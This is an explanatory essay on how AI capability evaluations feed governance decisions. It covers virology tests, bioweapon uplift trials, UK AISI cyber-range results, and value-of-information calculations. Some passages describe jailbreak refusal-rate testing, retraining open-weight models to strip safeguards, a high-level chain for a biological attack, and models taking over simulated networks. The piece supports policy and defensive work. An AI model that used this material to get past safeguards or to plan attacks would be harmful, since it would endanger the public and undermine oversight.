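# When an AI Capability Evaluation Informs a Governance Decision

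## What are capability evaluations, and which decisions do they feed?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer questions about viruses, find flaws in software or complete a long task. AI companies and governments run these tests on new models, often before release, and use the results to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, investigate it or leave it alone. A governance body is whoever has to make that decision on behalf of the public or a company, such as a regulator, a ministry or a committee inside the company. Other tests examine what a model tends to do when nobody steers it, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep users away from the model's dangerous abilities.

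A high score on a capability evaluation can still leave a governance decision open. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio uses a question set called the Virology Capabilities Test to assess practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. In 2026, Anthropic gave the test to one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 0.574, against 0.221 for human experts, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. That is a serious result for anyone worried about biological weapons, but it is compatible with a regulator blocking the model, demanding stronger safeguards or doing nothing. An older model already on sale, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 0.483, more than twice the experts' score. A score on written questions also doesn't establish whether a person with bad intentions would get further with the model than without it, or whether the public version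 would answer at all.

### From exam questions to trials with people

Evaluations differ considerably in how closely they resemble the activity people fear. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Kevin Wei's 2025 talk on the work of the US think tank RAND, ranks them by realism, with more realistic evaluations requiring more money, time and expert labour.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are the most basic type of capability evaluation. The model picks an answer from a list, and a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. Some test-makers make this format harder. In part of SecureBio's material, the model has to select every correct option, which makes it less likely to earn the mark by guessing.

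In the next kind of evaluation, the model writes its own answer. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it adds a source of error because someone has to judge the answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that the judge may be a person or another AI model, and that an AI judge may favour answers from a model in its own family.

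The next level up is long-form tasks, which test whether a model can reach a complex goal through many steps with little or no help. Wei credits this format to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. These tasks still test the model alone, but most of the harms that worry governments involve a person using a model.

The most realistic evaluations test people using the model. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. A human uplift study usually measures this with a randomised controlled trial in which only some participants have the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other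 also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covered the key steps. The groups were small and produced only written plans, so even this type of evaluation is some way from testing what people could do in a laboratory.

In a later virology trial of this kind, mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview in an agentic set-up, where the model works through many steps with tools. Participants who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, and those who used Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The gap between the control group and the other groups is evidence about uplift. The gap between the two models is evidence about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. A regulator deciding only about Mythos Preview will want the second comparison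 more than the first.

People use the word "uplift" loosely, which can mislead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines it as help beyond what the user already knows. By that definition, a model gives uplift even if it only repeats what the user could have found in ten minutes with a search engine. Under a stricter definition, which counts only help beyond what such a search would turn up, the same model gives almost none. The article concerns DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. Its research lead describes the aim as finding out how much uplift a novice could get. As FedScoop reports it, though, the benchmark scores the answers of about 30 models, the best of which were right about 67 per cent of the time. Estimating how much a novice would gain from answers of that quality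 takes either a trial or a further argument.

Carro and colleagues define capability evaluation narrowly enough to exclude studies of a system's effects once it is in use, which usually involve human subjects. Uplift trials run before release are a borderline case. For a governance body, whether a study counts as a capability evaluation matters less than knowing whether its results measure a model's answers or people's work.

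At every level, the score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, time or further training. A model that can browse the web and generate a lot of text may succeed at a task that the same model fails when asked once in a chat window. Carro and colleagues therefore want evaluation reports to state the model's exact version and operating conditions, including query limits.

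### Threat models as chains

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to a particular harm. A simple threat model for a biological attack by a small group has five steps. First, a group that intends to attack gets access to a capable model. They choose a pathogen and plan the attack. They obtain materials, perhaps by ordering synthetic DNA from a firm that screens its orders. They do the laboratory work and fix what goes wrong. Finally, they release the pathogen, and the outbreak spreads faster than the public-health response can contain it.

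If every link has to hold, the chance that an attempt ends in harm is the product of the chances of the links, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones held:

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

In an invented example, if a model raises p₄, the chance of getting through the laboratory work, from 0.1 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds triples. But if p₃, the chance of obtaining the materials, is only 0.01, the overall chance still cannot exceed 0.003. Whether that is alarming depends on how many people try and how many would die, and virology scores don't measure either.

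Each kind of test touches some links and misses others.

| Link | Tests that touch it |
|---|---|
| Intent, and access to a model | No capability test; tests of safeguards and checks on users bear on access |
| Choice of pathogen and planning | Multiple-choice and open-ended knowledge questions; trials in which people draft a plan |
| Obtaining materials | Tests of whether a model can get DNA orders past screening; trials in which people draft a plan |
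| Laboratory work | Questions on laboratory problems, such as the Virology Capabilities Test; long-form virology tasks; virology uplift trials |
| Release and public-health response | None of the tests described above |

The links also interact. For example, Mythos Preview could design DNA sequences that would assemble into working plasmids (small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes), or sequences that would evade the screening of DNA orders, but it could not reliably design sequences that did both. An attacker who takes this route needs both, so two separate passing results would have made the model look more dangerous than the joint result does.

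How realistic an evaluation is and which link in the chain it tests are therefore separate matters. A cheap question set on the link where most attempts would fail gives a regulator more to act on than an expensive trial on a link that any competent student can already manage. Wei similarly objects to evaluations that produce only a number, because without a concrete risk model it is unclear what the number means for real-world risk.

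### The model, the model with safeguards, and the deployment

A claim such as "the model can help make a weapon" may refer to the bare model, the safeguarded model, or the deployment, and results about one are often mistaken for results about another. The bare model is the trained system with its refusals and filters removed or reduced. The safeguarded model is the same system with its protections on. The deployment is the safeguarded model plus the conditions of its use, such as who has access, which tools the model can use, and who monitors for misuse.

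Anthropic's 2026 releases clearly show the difference between a model's capability and its risk. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to a small number of trusted partners. Testing the model without safeguards gives one result for both configurations. Their risks differ because Fable 5 relies on filters to keep dangerous help from the public, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.

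Evaluators who want to measure a model's full ability try to test it without safeguards. When it announced new agreements with AI companies in May 2026, the US testing centre (then called CAISI) said that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Where evaluators cannot get such a version, a model may score low because it refuses questions it could answer. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in some of its sets, so it corrects for refusals when it compares models.

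Tests of safeguards, by contrast, don't measure what a model can do without them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's model Beam, with its safeguards in place, refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9 per cent of the time. But Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and a user with some skill can retrain it to stop refusing. Its abilities without safeguards therefore matter far more than they would if it stayed on its maker's servers. DualChem's results cover both abilities and safeguards. Scale AI measured models' accuracy and whether they declined to answer, and found that they mostly answered even the questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use, meaning open to both good and harmful ends.

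### Two sorts of threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or policy calls for a specified response. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. It tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, and placed it above the High threshold but below Critical. Such thresholds are attractive because a test can show fairly directly whether a model has reached them.

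A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, or of its probability, above which a body judges a risk unacceptable. A hypothetical example is a one in ten thousand chance per year that a model contributes to an attack that kills more than a thousand people. Risk is closer than capability to what the public cares about, but it is much harder to measure. Getting from a capability threshold to a risk threshold requires knowing the threat model, the safeguards and how the model is deployed, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could fall on opposite sides of a risk threshold even though they have the same underlying abilities.

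Wei wants evaluators to refer to risk thresholds because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. A body that always compares each model with the previous one may approve every model, even if the risk rises a lot overall.

### Who decides, and what they can do

The same evaluation result has different implications for different bodies because they can take different actions. The legal basis for those actions affects when a body can take them.

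| Body | What it can do about a model |
|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Demand information; test the model; require safeguards; restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market; fine its provider |
| US Commerce Department | Restrict a technology's transfer to foreign countries or foreign nationals through export controls; arrange testing |
| CAISI, Commerce's testing centre | Test models by agreement with their developers; report to them and to other agencies |
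| UK AI Security Institute | Test models, publish findings, advise ministers and developers; it does not license models |
| US state authorities, such as those of California and New York | Demand safety documents and incident reports; seek penalties when a developer breaks its duties |
| A company's release committee | Release, delay or withhold a model; add safeguards; limit access to chosen customers |

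In the United States, the body that tests AI models is separate from those with the power to act on the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, does the testing. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to give the centre early access, and that the centre had no permanent legal standing.

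In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, added a second track, a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so Mythos Preview's virology score, however high, could not have triggered it.

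Outsiders can see little of how these results inform decisions. In September, the framework for the new reviews was still confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the companies nor the government had to release results. Officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while the order took effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt seems to have been partial, since NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released later that month. By November, CAISI had no permanent head, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of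 its British counterpart's.

Companies have the widest choice of actions and the earliest access to results, so most evaluations inform company decisions first. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports on knowledge questions, long virology tasks, an uplift trial and other biology tests. Anthropic could not rule out from these results that the model gave the kind of uplift its policy is meant to prevent, and it released the model under a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and gave it safeguards similar to those of the earlier Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In both cases, the tests helped the company choose from a graded set of protections it had already prepared.

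## When does a test result bear on a decision and not only on a threat?

A test has decision relevance for a given body if at least one of its possible results would change what that body should do. Suppose a regulator intends to restrict a model, and a test then shows that the model is more dangerous than she thought. She will still restrict it. If she would also have restricted it after the most reassuring possible result, she has learned something about the threat, but nothing that bears on her decision.

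### The value of information

The criterion comes from decision analysis. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard objected to how people were applying Claude Shannon's theory of information outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so two equally unlikely events carry the same amount of information, even if one is financial ruin and the other is trivial. Howard argued that someone making a decision also has to consider the consequences.

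Howard's example is a firm bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The firm doesn't know its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Howard worked out how much the firm should pay to learn each number exactly. Learning the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as learning its own cost. A firm that knows the rival's bid can bid just below it, or stay out if the price is too low, whereas knowing its own cost only leads it to adjust its bid a little.

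The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a test result before deciding. Written in terms of losses, and leaving aside what the test itself costs, it is:

value of a test = L₀ − Σ P(r) × L(r)

L₀ is the expected loss from the best action without the test. P(r) is the chance of result r, and L(r) is the expected loss from the best action after the body sees r. The test's value can't be negative, because the body can ignore the result. It is zero when the same action is best after every possible result.

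### An invented example

A governance body is deciding whether to restrict a new model or release it unrestricted. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that unrestricted release would lead to a particular serious harm. That harm would be a loss of 100, in whatever unit the body uses. Restriction would be a loss of 10 whether or not the model is dangerous, because people would lose the use of it. For simplicity, we assume that restriction always prevents the harm.

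If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has an expected loss of 100p and restriction has a loss of 10. The two are equal at the action threshold:

p* = cost of restriction ÷ harm = 10 ÷ 100 = 10 per cent

The body should restrict the model above 10 per cent and release it below that. At 20 per cent, with no further evidence, it restricts the model and loses 10.

Now the body can run Test A, which flags 90 per cent of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.9) and gives a negative result for 70 per cent of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.7). Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. Test A would flag 180 of the dangerous models and 240 of the harmless ones, so a model that tests positive has a 180 in 420 chance of being dangerous, or 43 per cent. Of the 580 models that test negative, 20 would be dangerous, or 3.4 per cent.

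After a positive the body restricts the model, as it would have done anyway. After a negative the probability is below the threshold, so it releases. The expected loss with the test is:

0.42 × 10 + 0.58 × 3.4 = 6.2

Test A is worth 3.8 because it lowers the expected loss from 10 to 6.2. A perfect test would be worth 8, lowering the expected loss to 2, because the body would then restrict the model only in the 20 per cent of cases where it is dangerous.

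Test B has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. It would flag 120 dangerous models and 160 harmless ones, so a flagged model again has a 43 per cent chance of being dangerous. It would pass 80 dangerous models and 640 harmless ones, so a model that passes has an 11 per cent chance. That is roughly half the body's prior estimate but still above 10 per cent, so the body restricts the model after either result. Its expected loss stays at 10, and the value of Test B is zero.

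Test B can't help with this decision because it misses too many dangerous models for a negative result to be reassuring enough. A body that chose by overall accuracy would still pick it, since it classifies 76 per cent of the models correctly, against 74 per cent for Test A.

Whether a test result bears on the decision depends on the loss from restricting the model. If that loss is 15, the threshold for restriction rises to 15 per cent, and a negative result on Test B now leads to release. Using the test lowers the expected loss from 15 to 12.2, so the same test on the same model is worth 2.8.

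| Cost of restriction | Best action without a test | Value of Test A | Value of Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Restrict | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Restrict | 3.8 | 0 |
| 15 | Restrict | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 25 | Release | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 | Release | 0 | 0 |

When the cost of restriction is very low or very high, neither test can change the body's decision. At a cost of 25, the body would release the model by default, but a positive result would lead it to restrict the model instead. A test's relevance therefore depends on the decision as well as the test.

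In their 1980 article *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into a practical rule. A doctor who suspects a disease can treat the patient, withhold treatment, or test first and act on the result. Pauker and Kassirer showed that testing makes sense only when the probability of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and above the upper limit, even a negative result wouldn't justify withholding it.

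In the invented example with restriction at 10, Test A can change the action if the body's starting probability is between 3.6 and 44 per cent, and Test B can change it if that probability is between 3.6 and 18 per cent. The body started at 20 per cent, just outside the range for Test B. A more optimistic body that started at 15 per cent would have had good reason to run Test B.

A governance body has to judge whether a test is relevant to a decision by all the results the test could return, including those it didn't. If the body would withhold a model without a test result, a positive result doesn't change its decision. The test was still worth running, because a negative result would have led the body to release the model.

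### AISI's simulated network attacks

Real evaluations of AI models have no known sensitivity or specificity. Medical researchers can check a test on patients whose diagnosis is certain, but evaluators have no set of models known to be dangerous in this sense. The criterion can still be applied roughly, by comparing what the body would do after the lowest plausible result with what it would do after the highest. If it would make the same decision in both cases, the test is irrelevant to that decision, even if the score is strong enough to rule a capability in or out.

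The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

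AISI then received a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower concerns operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before.

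In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, so the results don't cover breaking in. Neither range has defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. However, the results understate the model's ability in one respect, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and the model was still improving at the cap.

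The rise from 3 completions to 6 changes fewer decisions than its size suggests. With ten attempts each, luck would give the newer checkpoint a lead this large nearly one time in five even if the two were equally able. The success at Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation. Even if the improvement is real, it may matter little to an attacker who can try again. At least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83 per cent of the time at the April rate and 99 per cent at the May rate. The difference matters more on a network where someone would notice the first failure, which the ranges don't simulate.

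### Releasing the model and guarding its weights

A company considering public release with safeguards can use part of this evidence. Because Mythos Preview finished the range, the company has a reason to add special protections against this sort of attack, and it would have had little reason if the model had stalled after a few steps. The range is relevant to how much protection the model needs, though 3 completions would probably have supported the same protections as 6.

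The company still doesn't know how often its safeguards stop someone who is trying to get around them. OpenAI has published such a figure for GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests try to get a model to drop its refusals. For models this capable, that difference could well change a release decision.

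Refusal rates still need interpretation. If every request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But a 32-step attack takes more than one answer, and a company that bans suspicious accounts may stop the user early. A more direct test would be to run the range on the public version, with a skilled person trying to keep the model going, and count the steps completed before the safeguards end the attempt.

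Safeguards matter much less when the company decides how heavily to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards, as users of an open-weight model can, so a test of the model without safeguards suits this decision. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that security must at least guard against the capabilities that tests have demonstrated. They add that it should go further, but that nobody can be certain how much further.

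To choose a level of security, the company also needs to know who might steal the weights, what they would gain, and how much each extra measure would reduce the chance of theft. Barnett and Thiergart report that experts think determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. Such a state presumably also employs people who can take over a weakly defended network, but it might still want the model because the model costs less than experts or can run many attacks at once. The Last Ones doesn't measure either advantage. A criminal group might gain more from the model but be less able to steal it.

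Test results can also come too late to guide security. A model's weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, before anyone has finished testing them. The checkpoint AISI tested in April was weaker than the one it tested in May. A company that waited for each result before improving its security could leave its best version protected by measures chosen for an older one.

### Publishing the weights

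Publishing a model's weights has benefits, such as private use and independent research, but no one can undo it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, repair safeguards, or withdraw the model.

The bare model's result is the right one to use in deciding whether to publish a model's weights, too. Because publication can't be reversed, the developer has reason to get that result first. The decision also depends on how the model compares with those that people can already download or soon will, which the result doesn't show. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, the marginal risk of publishing another is small. If the nearest equivalent is some months away, publishing gives people that much less time to prepare.

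AISI estimates how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the closed models that perform about as well and counting the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when AISI made the estimate. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks that test separate skills. On the longer cyber ranges, it performed like Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The estimated lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

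The estimate is rough. AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. It also made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, which may make the gap look slightly larger than it is. Barry reaches a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

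AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made, so adding seven months to April doesn't establish that an open-weight equivalent was due by November. The lag also depends on the decisions it might inform. It stays short only as long as some capable developers keep publishing their weights, and a developer who publishes because others soon will helps keep it short.

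In a real case, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. On 23 July the British and American testing centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models with their safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

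A body that could have stopped Kimi K3's publication would have cared most about how it compared with GLM-5.2, which was already available to download. Kimi K3 was clearly better, but in another test it failed in all 41 tasks to produce an exploit that runs the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. Neither testing centre could stop Moonshot AI, so the practical question for them and the governments they serve was what to tell the people who run networks.

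### Warning network operators

A warning imposes little burden compared with restricting a model, so a low probability of harm is enough to justify one. AISI used its April result to urge organisations to apply security updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep logs. This was good advice before the test and would have been even if Mythos Preview had failed, so the result had little bearing on the content of the warning and more on how urgently to issue it.

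A network operator deciding whether to spend more money needs to know how closely the simulated network resembles their own. The Last Ones is fairly similar to the network of an organisation with unpatched machines and nobody watching them. It doesn't closely resemble the network of a bank with a round-the-clock security team, so the bank can't tell from the April or May result how an attack on it would go.

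AISI filled part of that gap in December by testing models on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no attack path deliberately left for the model to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI and the security company SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

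This result is more useful to an operator with decent security, but it also has gaps, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists. The models had their safeguards off. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for passwords and other credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, this one also had no cloud services or real users.

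A mistake in the set-up let the models make connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they effectively began with a foothold that AISI hadn't meant to give them, though they had no login details. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network. Until it does, an operator choosing between stronger outer defences and better separation inside the network can't learn from this range whether a model would get past the outer defences.

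The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh. He cautioned that the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. The result would have been much harder to turn into a warning without that knowledge, which the range couldn't provide.

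Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that Haigh acknowledged his advice wasn't new. Some of it is expensive to follow, though. He told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they couldn't scan, patch or monitor them. An operator might reasonably have decided that the April result didn't justify shutting down a working system but that the December result did. How soon operators need to act depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind. Haigh estimated the lag at 4 to 6 months and expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, so operators shouldn't count on OpenAI's safeguards to protect them for long.

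### Objections to the criterion

People who decide about AI models seldom agree on how likely harm is or how much would be lost by restricting a model, but a criterion that depends on those numbers can often be applied with a range of estimates. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) covers AI systems that judge people, such as hiring tools, but one of its recommendations applies here too. When the evidence supports only a range of values, a regulator should ask whether the proposed action remains justified across the whole range.

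Suppose that in the invented example one official puts the cost of restriction at 5 and another puts it at 40. Before any test, the first wants to restrict the model and the second wants to release it. Both would restrict it after a positive result on Test A, when the probability of danger is 43 per cent, and both would release it after a negative result, when the probability is 3.4 per cent. They can therefore agree to run the test and act on the result even if they still disagree about the cost.

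Test B wouldn't settle the officials' argument, because the first official would restrict the model even after a negative result, when the probability is still 11 per cent. A better estimate of what would be lost by restricting the model might help them more than arguing about Test B again.

This reply has limits. If one adviser thinks the harm would be 100 and another thinks it would be 100,000, their thresholds are 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent. No realistic test would lower the second adviser's estimate from 20 per cent to below 0.01 per cent, so Test A is relevant only to the first adviser's decision. The calculation shows that they disagree about the size of the harm, which a capability evaluation doesn't measure, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

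Another objection is that evaluations have purposes beyond the immediate decision. Barnett and Thiergart mention basic research, early warning about effects on society, and shared reference points for debates about regulation. Some of these are later decisions, and the criterion covers them if someone can say which decisions they are. For example, AISI learned from its April result that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models from one another, and it went on to build harder ones. If every model had stalled early in The Last Ones, that work would have been less pressing. The result was relevant to AISI's decision about what to test next, whatever it meant for decisions about Mythos Preview.

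The formula for the value of information leaves out accountability. Constantin reports that when AISI tested the two Astra models on Zero Energy, its results supported OpenAI's judgement that both had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, so the confirmation may have changed nothing. But a company that expects an outside check has a reason to rate its models honestly, even if no single result ever changes a decision. A body that tests models to hold companies accountable should count this benefit separately.

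A test can also be worth running for research even if it has no bearing on any current decision. But it would be a mistake to cite such a test as the grounds for a restriction that would have gone ahead regardless.

Several tests together may change an action that none of them would change alone. In the invented example, with restriction at 10, suppose the body can run two tests as good as Test B whose errors are independent. Of the 1,000 models, 544 would pass both, and 32 of those (5.9 per cent) would be dangerous. That share is below the threshold, so two negative results lead to release. The pair is therefore worth 2.2, although each test alone is worth nothing. Howard found a milder version of this effect in his bidding example, where knowing both numbers is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

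A body should apply the criterion to the set of tests it could run, as well as to each one. It may not need to run them all. If the first Test B comes back positive, a second can't bring the probability below the threshold, so the body can stop there. Different kinds of test can also complement each other. A company deciding whether to release a model may not change its decision because of a cyber range result or a safeguard test result alone, but may change it if the two together show that the model is capable and its safeguards are weak.

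Combining tests helps most when their errors are independent, and often they aren't. If evaluators failed to give a model the right tools in one test, they may well make the same mistake in the next, so a second negative result adds little. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also share a gap, because neither has any defenders. An operator with a well-monitored network therefore learns little more from a model that finishes both than from a model that finishes one.

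## What can a high or a low score establish?

Some tests are informative mainly when a model does badly on them, and others mainly when it does well. Suppose a governance body fears that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work with a dangerous virus. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses almost certainly can't do that. If it answers them all, the body has learned little, because many people who know the textbook lack laboratory skills. A trial in which novices use the model to do similar but harmless laboratory work is more informative when the model does well. If the novices succeed where others without the model fail, that is strong evidence of the danger. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or the novices may have asked it the wrong questions.

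Failing a test rules out a dangerous capability if every model that could do the dangerous task would also pass the test. Passing rules the capability in, meaning it shows that the capability is present, if every model that passes could also do the task. Few tests meet both conditions, because one that did would have to be exactly as hard as the dangerous task.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. On an easy test, 99 per cent of the dangerous models score high, but so do 60 per cent of the harmless ones. On a realistic test, 40 per cent of the dangerous models score high and only 1 per cent of the harmless ones do.

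| Test | Chance that a high scorer is dangerous | Chance that a low scorer is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| Realistic | 91 per cent | 13 per cent |

A body that restricts any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous would restrict this one by default. A low score on the easy test would lead it to release the model, but no score on the realistic test would, because even a low one leaves the chance at 13 per cent. If the body's initial estimate had been 5 per cent, it would have released the model by default. A high score on the realistic test would then have led it to restrict the model, by raising the chance to 68 per cent, while a high score on the easy test would have raised it to only 8 per cent.

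These figures depend on how well evaluators elicit each model's abilities. If they fail to do so for one dangerous model in five, only 160 of the 200 dangerous models score high on the easy test. A model that scores low then has an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the body would no longer release it.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When a model completes a task without cheating, evaluators know that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound on its capability. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because someone else may get better results from the same model. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests on finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of a block of memory. A project called Naptime then gave the model new scaffolding, the software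 that gives a model tools and organises its steps. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions of the same kind, but the problems real attackers face aren't limited to that kind. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may do considerably better in the real world, where it can try approaches the evaluators didn't test.

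A developer that cites low scores as evidence of safety is treating them as an upper bound on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the assumptions behind that step in *Declare and Justify*. The evaluators must have considered every route to harm that an attacker might find, and they must have drawn out enough of the model's ability. Passing the test must also be necessary for the dangerous task. For example, a model's failure to get DNA orders past screening is weak evidence of safety if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen.

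How hard evaluators must work to draw out a model's abilities depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. A company can give them an advantage by letting them retrain the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. The same low score can therefore be reasonably reassuring about a model on its maker's servers but much less reassuring about an open-weight model.

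If the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own, it isn't enough for evaluators to be better than human attackers at drawing out its abilities, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator found. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming that evaluators have found all of the model's abilities. They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and that development stop if the defence is inadequate.

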